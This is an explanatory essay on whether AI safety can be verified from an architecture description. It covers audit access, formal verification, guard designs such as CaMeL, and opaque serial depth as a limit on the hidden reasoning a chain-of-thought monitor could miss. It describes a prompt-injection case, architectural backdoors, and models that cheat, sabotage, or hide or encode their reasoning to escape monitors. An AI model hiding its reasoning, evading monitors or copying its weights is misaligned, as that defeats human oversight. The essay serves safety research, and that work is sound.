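# Can an outside party verify that an AI system is safe from a description of its architecture?

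## What an architecture description contains and what verifying safety would require

An architecture description specifies the kinds of layers in an AI model's network, their sizes, how they connect, and how the model's outputs feed back in. Some descriptions also cover the software around the model. An architecture description does not include the numbers the model learned in training or the data it learned them from. Developers of open models often publish detailed descriptions, while developers of closed models tend to treat the same facts as trade secrets.

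Suppose a company sends an outside expert an architecture description and a statement that the model is safe, but nothing else. The expert cannot query the model, inspect its internals, read the training data or talk to the engineers. How much of the company's statement could the expert confirm? This is an extreme version of a common situation, in which auditors ask for more access to AI models and companies resist, citing trade secrets and privacy. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes this dispute as unresolved. A company that largely got its way might provide only the document.

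### The parts of an AI system

A neural network passes numbers through successive layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, and the weights determine the network's output for a given input. An algorithm, rather than an engineer, sets the weights during training by running the network on examples and adjusting them to reduce its errors. Engineers choose the architecture, which is the number of layers, the number of units in each layer, and how the layers are connected. If the network were a spreadsheet, the architecture would be the cells and the formulas that link them, and the weights would be the values in the cells.

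Most leading general-purpose models are transformers, a family of architectures whose "attention" mechanism lets the model draw on the most relevant parts of its input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, divides the development of such models into stages. In pre-training, the developer trains the network on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound to produce a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, the developer refines it, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising ones that they do not. Much of what people mean by a model's safety, such as its refusal to help with a crime, comes from post-training.

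A trained model is only one part of a product such as ChatGPT, which is a system of several models plus a chat interface, filters, web access and other software. A model's deployment configuration consists of the settings, tools, permissions and surrounding software with which a developer runs it. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), this configuration includes the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's words), the tools and data the model can access, the settings that control how the program picks each next word, and scaffolding, the code that lets a model plan and act over many steps. Scaffolding can significantly change performance even when the model stays the same.

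### What a published description lists

Google DeepMind released the Gemma 3 family of models in 2025. The models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download their weights, the numbers learned in training. *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025) gives the component list of the largest version, which has about 27 billion weights. The table shows the main entries beside those of Gemma 4 31B, a successor from 2026. A token is a word or a piece of a word.

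| Entry | What it fixes | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | Steps that each token passes through | 62 | 60 |
| Width | Numbers that represent a token between layers | 5,376 | 5,376 |
| Feed-forward width | Size of the larger block inside each layer | 21,504 | 21,504 |
| Attention pattern | Mix of short-range and long-range layers | 5 local to 1 global | 5 local to 1 global |
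| Local window | How far a local layer reaches | 1,024 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Context length | Longest text the model handles | 128,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens |

An outside expert can use a list like this to check whether a model's published description is consistent with itself. Each layer consists mostly of grids of weights, and Ji gives their dimensions. For Gemma 3 27B, those dimensions work out to about 413 million weights per layer, or 25.6 billion across 62 layers. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the same total for the weights outside the vocabulary table and the image encoder, so the description passes this check. But any set of 25.6 billion numbers, including random ones, would fit the list equally well.

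The list leaves out training, which the technical report covers in outline. Google DeepMind trained the 27B version of Gemma 3 on 14 trillion tokens of text and images, after filtering out some unsafe and personal material. It later trained the model with rewards for helpfulness, mathematics, coding and reasoning, and steered it away from harmful content. The base model and the finished assistant have the same architecture, so the component list would be the same before and after safety training. Google also used Gemma 3 to build ShieldGemma 2, a filter that labels images as dangerous, sexually explicit or violent, so a conversational assistant and a safety filter can come from the same family of designs.

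Of the two models in the table, Gemma 3 27B scores 42.4 on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and Gemma 4 31B scores 84.3, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). In *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, the machine-learning author Raschka guesses that training data and recipe account for much of the gain, because the core design changed less than the scores did. However, the newer model's global layers differ in some details, and Google has published no experiment that separates the causes. The newer model also has a "thinking mode", in which it writes out its reasoning before answering, and the older one does not. An architecture document's list of layers would not show this difference, because Google DeepMind added the thinking mode in later training and users switch it on with a marker in the prompt.

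### What a verifier has to settle

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines three terms for outside scrutiny that are often confused. *Verification* is confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. *Evaluation* is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. An *audit* is a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Counting Gemma's layers to check Ji's list is verification, while measuring how often Gemma gives dangerous advice is evaluation. An audit might include both and also examine how the company decides what to release.

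"The model is safe" is too vague to verify. The company has to say what the model will not or cannot do, and under what conditions. An expert working from an architecture description then faces three separate questions.

One question is whether the description is accurate. Anyone can check this for Gemma 3 by downloading the weights and comparing their dimensions with those in the description. For a closed model, an expert who has only the description must rely on the developer's word. An evaluator who can see the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word may be able to work out the network's width from them, as Charnock and colleagues note, but that evaluator already has more than a document.

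The next question is one of *inference*, whether the safety claim follows from the description if every entry in it is correct. Ji's list for Gemma 3 27B has inputs only for text and images, so it follows that the model cannot take in sound directly. It does not follow that the model will refuse to help with a weapon, since the same list describes the base model, which has not been trained to refuse. A description can also support a claim partly. An expert with a sufficiently full description can calculate a model's opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation it can do between points that people can read. That number limits some kinds of hidden reasoning but does not show whether any takes place.

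The remaining requirement is *identity*, meaning that the described model is the one in use. A true description and a sound argument are worth little if the company serves customers a different system, which can happen without bad faith. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding may mislead within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting models and the software around them, and users change their behaviour. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, outside evaluators should normally get at least 20 business days with a model, and Charnock and colleagues point out that the developer may change it significantly in that time, even before release.

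A check that the running system is the one described has to cover its weights and deployment configuration as well as its architecture. Gemma's base model and its assistant would both pass a check that the network has 62 layers of the stated width, although their weights differ. Gemma 3 cannot take in sound, but a developer who connects it to a transcription program has a system that can respond to speech. The conclusion that Gemma 3 cannot process speech recordings would still follow from its description, but it would not hold for the product.

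### Presence and absence

How hard the inference question is depends heavily on whether the claim is that a model has some property or that it lacks one (an absence claim). One clear demonstration is enough to show that a model has some ability, such as writing working malware. No single demonstration can establish an absence claim, such as that a model has no hidden objective or that no prompt will get past its safeguards. Testing many inputs helps, but Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) stress in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that there are too many possible inputs for anyone to cover. Testers therefore have to guess which ones matter.

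Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model that hides a property throughout testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it. More tests of the same kind cannot tell the two apart while the hiding succeeds. This is a point of logic, but how often it matters depends on whether real models can keep up the concealment. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower properties, such as demographic bias or robustness to specified disturbances. They reserve their objection for high-stakes claims about hidden objectives, deception and catastrophic capability.

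An architecture description is even weaker evidence than a behavioural record. The two models' behavioural records match only if the model with the hidden objective conceals it, but their architecture descriptions can match without any concealment, because an objective learned in training is stored in the weights. An architecture description can still show that a model lacks something if that holds for every possible setting of the weights, as with the claim about sound.

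### Kinds of access

The expert could also ask for other kinds of access. Casper and colleagues borrow the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing and add two of their own. One of these, outside-the-box, names a separate kind of access. In the table, activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes while processing an input, and gradients measure how a small change in an input or a weight would change the result.

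| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and sees outputs | Test sets, hand-written attacks, automated attacks that need only outputs |
| Grey-box | Also sees some internal information, such as output probabilities or selected activations | Attacks that use those probabilities as a guide |
| White-box | Inspects weights, activations and gradients, and can train the model further | Attacks that use gradients, study of internal mechanisms, further training to bring out dormant abilities |
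| Outside-the-box | Sees material about the system: methods, code, documentation, training data, deployment details, internal test results | Review of the developer's methods and data, better-aimed tests of other kinds |

The first three kinds of access form a scale. How far along it an auditor needs to go is disputed, and Goyal and colleagues found that the answer depends on the audit task. Outside-the-box access is separate from that scale, since an auditor can have all of a developer's paperwork without being able to query the model, or full use of the weights without knowing what data produced them. Casper and colleagues also coined the term "de facto white-box access" for an arrangement in which auditors can run any analysis they like on the developer's model but cannot copy the weights, which partly addresses the companies' worry about secrets.

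An architecture description is a small part of outside-the-box access. It falls under documentation, along with some hyperparameters, the settings engineers choose before training. By itself, it permits none of the tests in the table's first three rows. It also doesn't permit most of the work in the fourth row, which requires the developer's data and test results.

Specialists in testing for dangerous capabilities seem to place little weight on architecture descriptions. Charnock and colleagues sort the information that evaluators could use into training data, deployment configurations, internal evaluations and safety mitigations. None of these groups includes the network's layer design, which they mention mainly as a secret that deeper access might expose. But their subject is finding out what a model can do, and the list of layers is still the natural place to start when assessing a claim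 about what a design makes impossible.

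## Mathematical proof: what holds whatever the weights are

Gemma 3's description shows that the model cannot take in sound, because no network built to that description could. An architecture defines a family of functions, one for each possible setting of the weights. A property can be proved from the description alone only if it holds for every setting the design allows. If it fails for even one setting, no such proof is possible, even if the developer's actual model has the property.

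### A worked example

Consider a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output:

f(x) = w₂ · max(0, w₁x + b)

The network multiplies the input x by the weight w₁ and adds another learned number b. It then applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies by the weight w₂. Suppose x always lies between 0 and 1, and the developer claims the output never exceeds 1.

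| Design | Weights | Output | Largest output | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncapped | w₁ = 1, b = 0, w₂ = 1 | x | 1 | Yes |
| Uncapped | w₁ = 3, b = 0, w₂ = 1 | 3x | 3 | No |
| Capped at 1 | Any | The smaller of f(x) and 1 | At most 1 | Yes |

The two uncapped networks have the same description, so an expert can't tell from that alone whether the claim is true. A final step that caps the output at 1 makes the claim true for every setting of the weights. The cap has to come last, because if the network multiplied the capped value by another learned number, training could push the output above 1 again.

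An expert who has the weights can check the uncapped networks by working out the range of values at each step. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives the general rule. If x lies between l and u, then wx + b lies between wl + b and wu + b when w is positive, and the two ends swap when w is negative. With w₁ = 1, the hidden unit's value runs from 0 to 1, and neither the ReLU nor multiplying by 1 changes that range. This proves the claim for every input between 0 and 1 without testing any of them. With w₁ = 3, the range is 0 to 3, and the output reaches 3 when x = 1.

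In larger networks this method gives ranges that are too wide, because it ignores how values depend on each other. Vorobyov and Ilyushin's example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. Their sum and their difference both lie between −2 and 2. Adding the sum to the difference gives 2x₁, which also lies between −2 and 2, but the method treats the two as unrelated and gives −4 to 4. Because its ranges are too wide, the method can fail to prove a true claim, but it never proves a false one. More elaborate methods keep track of the dependencies but need more computation.

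### Guarantees built into a design

The simplest guarantees of this kind limit a system's possible outputs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network produces five scores, one for each possible advisory, such as a turn or "clear of conflict". The system issues the advisory with the lowest score, so it can only issue one of those five, whatever the weights. But avoiding a collision depends on which advisory it issues when another aircraft approaches, and the design does not determine that.

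A design can also guarantee that a network is monotonic, meaning that its output never falls when a given input rises. In the worked example, replacing w₁ and w₂ with the squares of two learned numbers is enough, because neither weight can then be negative. Every step then preserves order, so the whole network does too. Database software needs this property when it estimates how many records a search will return, since a broader search can't return fewer. If the design doesn't guarantee monotonicity, someone has to check the trained network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest for verification software that includes several tasks of this kind.

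If a network has a Lipschitz bound of K, changing the input by some amount changes the output by at most K times as much. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so in the worked example K is at most |w₁w₂|. A design that rescales both weights to lie between −1 and 1 therefore guarantees a bound of K = 1. This does not guarantee that the output stays below 1, because b can take any value. With b = 5 and both weights at 1, the output ranges from 5 to 6.

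Lipschitz bounds suit image classifiers, where a small change in the pixels shouldn't change the label, but are a poor fit for language models, where a single word such as "not" ought to change the answer. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), training transformers under a global bound reduces accuracy, and the resulting guarantees are too weak to justify the loss.

All these guarantees assume that the expert has read and understood the whole design. Designs can contain deliberately hidden flaws, as Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) document in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*.

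### What a transformer cannot compute in one pass

For transformers, the best-known guarantee of this type concerns the difficulty of the problems they can solve. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) compares transformers with threshold circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each test whether enough of their inputs are on. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long its input, and each layer processes all the tokens in parallel. The paper proves that if the precision of the transformer's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length, a threshold circuit of fixed depth and moderate size can reproduce anything the transformer computes in one pass. Complexity theorists call the class of problems that such circuits can solve TC⁰.

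If some widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are true, no such transformer can exactly solve every case of certain problems in a single pass, whatever its weights. Merrill and Sabharwal's examples include systems of linear equations, logical satisfiability and a standard form of AI planning. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the limit to transformers that compute with numbers far more precise than any practical model uses.

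The theorem is too weak to show that a model can plan a harmful act only by writing the plan down. It applies only to sufficiently large inputs, so a model may still solve small planning problems in one pass. It also covers only exact solutions, and a rough plan could do plenty of harm. It stops applying once a model reads its own earlier output, as every chatbot does after its first token. For a particular model, opaque serial depth is a more useful number.

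### Why no design guarantees honesty

Any ordinary text-generating network has some setting of its weights that makes "yes" the most likely reply to every question, including "Is seven an even number?" So a description of the architecture can't prove that a model is truthful. Honesty is even harder to prove, because it depends on whether a model's statements match what the model internally represents as true. Nor can the description prove that a model has no hidden objective, since researchers can train models with the same architecture to pursue different objectives.

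If a designer added a final step to block false sentences, as the cap blocks numbers above 1, the expert would have to verify the weights of that step too. Unlike comparing a number with 1, recognising a false sentence takes knowledge of the world, and so much of it that the step would have to learn it from data.

A designer could restrict the architecture until no choice of weights produces a dishonest model, but general-purpose models are useful because their architectures allow such a broad range of behaviour. Merrill and Sabharwal also constructed a transformer that can carry out any fixed-depth threshold circuit that a user writes into its prompt. Such a network's computation depends on its instructions as well as its weights, so a designer could hardly keep the good behaviour and exclude the bad by choosing layers.

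### Guarding a model from outside

Aircraft and nuclear engineers use a different method to get guarantees about a system with an unreliable part. They put a simpler component between that part and anything it could damage. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) applies this method to AI, using a "guard" that checks what the AI component proposes and blocks anything unsafe. If engineers can fully verify the guard, they can vouch for the whole system while assuming little or nothing about the AI.

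Bloomfield and Rushby argue against relying on tests instead, because enough testing would take too long. Commercial aircraft must have no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. If a system has run for a given time without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for as long again without failing is only about even. Showing that an aircraft meets the standard by testing alone would take around a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Aircraft makers don't need that much testing because they also understand how their systems work, but nobody understands a large neural network that well.

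Proof assistants, programs that check mathematical proofs step by step, are a good example of a guard. A language model can produce a proof by any method, and the proof assistant's small core will reject the proof if it is wrong. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) notes that users therefore don't need to trust the model.

CaMeL, a framework from 2025, applies the idea to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads. Suppose a user asks an agent to email some meeting minutes to a colleague, and an attacker has inserted an instruction in the minutes to send them elsewhere. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, one model receives only the user's request and turns it into a plan. A separate "quarantined" model reads the minutes but has no tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan, tracks where each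 piece of data came from, and applies security rules before every use of a tool. The attacker's instruction may spoil a summary of the minutes, but it can't add a step to the plan, and a suitable rule will block any email to an address taken from the minutes.

CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents under attack. Restricting an agent also prevents it from completing some tasks, such as those in which the right next step depends on what an untrusted document says. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes this loss as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at writing plans.

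An outside expert could use the interpreter's code and security rules to support a claim about prompt injection, which a list of the models' layers could not support. The claim would be narrow, because CaMeL does not stop a user from asking for something harmful or ensure that a summary is accurate.

Guards work best when harm has to pass through a narrow channel that simple software can check, such as a payment or an outgoing email. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the guard on a self-driving car has to recognise other vehicles, which itself takes AI. They suggest layers of guards, with the simplest and best understood at the bottom. General-purpose assistants are even harder to guard because, as they concede in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), it is not easy to specify a correct answer or check for one. They still think that aligning an opaque model is intractable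 and that engineers should work on using unsafe AI safely. That advice is more convincing for an agent that makes payments than for a chatbot that answers questions about biology, whose dangerous output is text that the guard would have to understand.

### How far proof gets with the weights

Having the weights settled the question in four steps in the worked example, but it often doesn't for a large network. Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Each ReLU either passes its value on or outputs zero. Once a checker has fixed which ReLUs do which, the rest of the problem is easy, but n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which allow up to about 10⁹⁰ combinations.

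Most cases are easier than the worst case, though. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, could ignore many of the ReLUs during its search, and it proved several properties of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. One was that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. This is a safety property of a real prototype, and nobody could have proved it from a description of the architecture.

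Nine years later, the tools are much better but still far from able to handle frontier models. The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million weights, about 1/200 as many as Gemma 3 27B. The tools had to show that changing some pixels of a given image, in some cases only one, would not change the label. The team behind the winning tool also proposed the competition's dedicated transformer benchmark. Because transformers are harder to verify than simpler networks, the team limited the benchmark's image classifiers to two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights, about 1/350,000 as many as Gemma 3 27B. These classifiers label about 60% of ordinary images correctly, and the tools again check whether tiny changes to an image can alter the label.

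Memory is one obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of one layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs take up about 4 gigabytes, not counting the memory the verifier needs for its own calculations. Time is another obstacle, as Ladner and colleagues report from a trial in which the winning tool had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 checks on six image classifiers. It failed to finish 2,994 of the checks, or 5%, including 14% of those on one network.

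Verification tools also make mistakes. In the main track of the competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample. The winner had one such answer and an unfinished newcomer had 955. Even a correct proof may assume exact arithmetic, while the running network rounds its numbers, so the two can differ on borderline results. An outside party would want to check a proof independently, and the competition's organisers hope future tools will produce proofs that allow this.

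For language models, researchers have made more progress by asking a narrower question. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh et al., 2025) takes a single prompt and calculates upper and lower limits on the probability that the model's reply will pass a given test. The limits start at 0 and 1. The program extends the most likely unfinished reply by one token, adds up the probabilities of the finished replies that pass or fail, and repeats. The limits narrow as the program runs, and they are valid whenever it stops. The method was tested on five open-weight models with between 4 billion and 70 billion weights, checking for leaks of private information, insecure code and toxic language. With the same computing budget, it certified prompts as risky up to 7.6 times as often as a method based on random sampling.

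Those models are large enough to be useful, and the guarantees are valid, but each covers only one prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues sample prompts instead, which gives a statistical estimate rather than a proof. In one exercise they concluded, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of a set of adversarial contexts were risky for every model on every task. That estimate depends on which prompts they chose to sample from. Childress and colleagues also survey proofs that some flaws in weights cannot be detected with any practical amount of computation.

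Nobody has written a formal definition of "safe", and a faster verifier would not supply one. Wadhwa and colleagues say that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so their guarantees hold relative to whichever test the user picks. If that test is a toxicity classifier, the proof shows what the classifier would accept, including what it accepts by mistake. A benchmark in the 2026 competition is a similar case. It concerns whether a chatbot recognises that a user is asking if it is human, but the proof covers only a network of about 4,000 weights, which sorts sentences after a much larger language model has turned them into lists of numbers.

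### Does Rice's theorem rule out verification?

Some writers argue that verification is impossible in principle, even with full access. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) bases much of this argument on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. An algorithm that could would also solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, and Alan Turing had already shown that no algorithm can solve it.

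Rice's theorem applies to programs with unlimited memory. A fixed network with a limited input length has a finite number of possible inputs, so a checker could test them all given enough time. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that certifying one fixed, finite structure is decidable by exhaustive search. The theorem therefore does not apply to a model such as Gemma 3 on its own.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, found the same boundary within transformers. They asked whether an algorithm can decide if some input makes a text-classifying transformer give a particular answer. No algorithm can do this for an idealised transformer with unlimited input length and unlimited precision. An algorithm does exist if the input length is limited, or if the network stores its numbers in a fixed number of bits, as real networks do, but it can take far too long to be practical.

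Rice's theorem comes closer to applying to an agent that can write to external storage, read it back and run programs, because with unlimited storage such an agent could carry out any computation. Even then, the theorem rules out only a universal method that works for all agents, and it may still be possible to prove a property of a particular agent. For example, if a verified guard blocks all payments above a limit, the agent behind it cannot make a larger payment, whatever it computes.

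Gumbau Mezquita's stronger point is that a safety certificate for a system today may not apply after the system rewrites itself. He proves that no general algorithm can predict whether a system will still be safe after its next rewrite. The proof assumes that the modification process can turn a safe system into an unsafe one. A process that installs only changes with a checked proof of safety would not meet that assumption, although it would also reject safe changes that nobody could prove safe. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness. This seems right, but safety engineers routinely make such sacrifices, and needing to make them does not prove that verification is impossible.

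### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest case for safety by design. It accepts these drawbacks and requires much more than an architecture. It proposes building AI systems with a quantitative guarantee, which at best would be a proof that the system always meets its specification. Failing that, the guarantee could be an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation.

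The guarantee depends on three components. A *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A *verifier* produces auditable evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The world model is necessary because most safety claims are about outcomes, which can't be checked from the system's output alone the way a reply's length can. For example, whether an instruction to a robot injures someone depends on where people are standing.

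Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot give enough confidence in a highly capable system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a good argument for seeking a theory, but bridge builders could draw on known laws of mechanics, and no one has comparable laws for how a chatbot's answers affect its users.

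The hardest requirement is that the world model cover every future effect relevant to the specification, if necessary by overestimating the danger. Engineers can write down speeds, distances and turning rates for a system that gives aircraft turning advice, but the world model for an assistant that talks to millions of people would have to include how they respond to what they read. Any effect the world model omits is outside the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to formalise, and suggest using several specifications at once or learning them from data.

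Since 2024 the clearest progress has been in the verifier. The leading models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in writing formal proofs, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, and researchers in programming languages now routinely use proof assistants to formalise their results. Proofs that once took too much skilled labour to attempt may become practical. But a model that writes proofs still needs a statement to prove, and Wadhwa and colleagues, like Bloomfield and Rushby, found in 2025 that this statement is missing for general-purpose assistants.

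Small systems with all three components exist. One set of problems in the 2026 competition covers nine standard control tasks. The tools must prove that a controller that starts in a safe state will stay in safe states, and each problem includes the rules for how the controlled system moves. The networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 weights, and the world model consists of two to six numbers and the rules for how they change.

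## Calculation from the design: how much a model can reason without writing it down

An expert with a detailed enough description of a model's architecture can calculate an upper limit on its opaque serial depth, meaning how much step-by-step work it can do before it has to write something down. This limit matters for safety because reading what models write as they reason is one of the main ways of overseeing them, though no architecture can guarantee that a model is honest.

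### Why a transformer has to write down long reasoning

A transformer produces text one token at a time. It chooses each token by running the text so far through its layers from first to last, a process called a forward pass. Each layer uses only results from the layer below, for the current token and the tokens before it, so a result from layer 40 can't reach layer 10 in the same pass. It can reach layer 10 in a later pass only if the model writes a token that reflects it, because that token becomes part of the next pass's input.

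Suppose a problem takes 1,000 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and each layer can do one step. A model with 62 layers can do 62 steps in one pass, so it needs 17 passes and has to write at least 16 tokens along the way. Making the layers wider doesn't help, because the steps have to happen in order.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why this matters to overseers. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read a model's chain of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour. Models that cheat on a task or sabotage data often write that they are doing so, in phrases as plain as "Let's hack". This may be partly a habit, which does not follow from the design and which a model could lose in training or suppress if it learned that someone was watching. But the design gives another reason to trust the chain of thought, because a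 model has to write down some of its steps, whatever its habits, if a task needs enough of them in sequence.

Knowing how much a model can reason without writing it down gives only limited evidence that it is safe. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the worst harms, such as a model secretly copying its weights to another computer, probably require long planning, but they call this an open question. A model might also write down only the innocent part of its reasoning, or use words in a sense that nobody else can decode. Korbak and colleagues expect current models to use words much as people do, because pre-training on human text teaches them to.

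### Counting the steps

The number of layers is a crude measure of how much a model can do in one pass, because engineers disagree about what counts as a layer and an attention layer performs more sequential steps than a simple one. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a more exact measure, taken from the mathematics of circuits.

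They treat the model's computation as a circuit, in which wires carry numbers between gates. A gate may do one of two things:

- combine two numbers by an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger, where the grouping of a long series doesn't affect the result
- transform a single number by a function made of smooth pieces, such as a ReLU

Each gate counts as one step, and the depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest path through it. Gates can work in parallel, so a thousand simultaneous multiplications take one step. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up, because each gate accepts only two numbers, so the circuit adds them in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on.

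Many different circuits can compute the same function. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a network's depth as the depth of the shallowest such circuit whose size grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of weights. Without the size limit, a huge table of every possible input and its answer would count as a shallow circuit. Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably intractable. But any circuit that computes the function within the size limit gives an upper bound on the depth, and the network's own code already describes one.

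The last part of the definition is a list of readable points, the places in the computation where people can understand what the model has produced. For an ordinary chatbot these are the tokens of the prompt, the chain of thought and the answer. Each readable point is some function of the readable points that feed into it. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of any of these functions:

opaque serial depth = max over readable points u of Depth(f_u)

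Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the counting with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units each, and one output.

| Part of the network | Multiply by weights | Add up | Apply ReLU | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Each unit in the first hidden layer has only one input, so it needs no addition and takes two steps, a multiplication and a ReLU. Each unit in the second has four inputs, so it takes four steps, with one to multiply, two to add the four products, and one to apply the ReLU. The output takes three steps because it does the same without the ReLU. The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 steps, whatever the weights are.

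With 1,024 units in each hidden layer instead of four, each sum would take ten rounds instead of two, and the total depth would be 25. The layers would be 256 times as wide, but the depth would increase less than threefold. Adding layers raises the depth much faster, because each one adds its full depth to the total.

### The figures for Gemma 3

The same method works for a real language model. In Gemma 3 27B, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count 185 steps for each of the 52 local layers. Each of the ten global layers takes 165 + 2 log₂ T steps, where T is the number of tokens in the text. Attention adds up numbers across the text twice, once to work out how much weight each token gets and once to combine what the tokens contribute. A local layer looks back over at most 1,024 tokens, so its count is fixed, but a global layer covers the whole text. Turning tokens into numbers at the start and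 back into tokens at the end takes another 52 steps:

52 × 185 + 10 × (165 + 2 log₂ T) + 52 = 11,322 + 20 log₂ T

At the model's maximum of 128,000 tokens, log₂ T rounds up to 17, so the bound is 11,662 steps. For the 1B version the formula is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, or 4,490 at its maximum of about 32,000 tokens. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to the larger model's bound, an increase of less than 0.2%. The larger model has about 27 times as many weights as the smaller one but only 2.6 times the depth.

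The published component list for Gemma 3 27B contains most of the inputs to this calculation, but the expert also needs the size of each attention head and the places where the network rescales its numbers. The result is one of the few safety-relevant figures that someone could calculate from a document alone, if the document is accurate.

Checking such a calculation by hand can take several hours. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that computes a bound from a model's code in a few seconds, without trained weights. Its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than the ones they calculated by hand, because it misses some shortcuts that would make the circuit shallower. Its upper bound for the 27B model is 14,856, which is looser but still valid.

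### How other designs compare

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also calculate how depth grows in different designs. In the table, L is the number of layers, D is the number of values representing each token, and T is the number of tokens. O(...) gives the rate of growth, ignoring constant factors.

| Design | Unreadable information that it carries forward | Bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
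| Ordinary transformer | Results that later tokens can use only in higher layers | O(L(log T + log D)) |
| Recurrent network | A running internal state, updated at every token | O((L + T) log D) |
| Continuous latent reasoning | The final internal state, fed back in at the bottom instead of a token | O(L × R × (log T + log D)), for R unwritten reasoning steps |
| Opaque persistent memory | Stored activations that later sessions read and rewrite | None in terms of L, T and D |

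In the recurrent network, a chain of reasoning can take at most L steps up through the layers and T steps along the text from one token to the next. With 62 layers and 128,000 tokens, nearly all the possible depth comes from the length of the text, which hardly affects the depth of a transformer.

Continuous latent reasoning multiplies the depth of a single pass by roughly the number of unwritten steps. With an opaque memory, each session can start from what the last one worked out, so the unwritten reasoning can continue for as long as the model is in use. An expert could still calculate a bound on the depth from the number of times the model writes to its memory, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect it to be too high to reassure anyone.

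A looped transformer is a less drastic change. It runs some or all of its layers several times before it writes each token. Running all of them four times makes it about four times as deep. A small number of loops therefore seems to keep the depth modest, except in a case described in *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability*, a post from September 2026.

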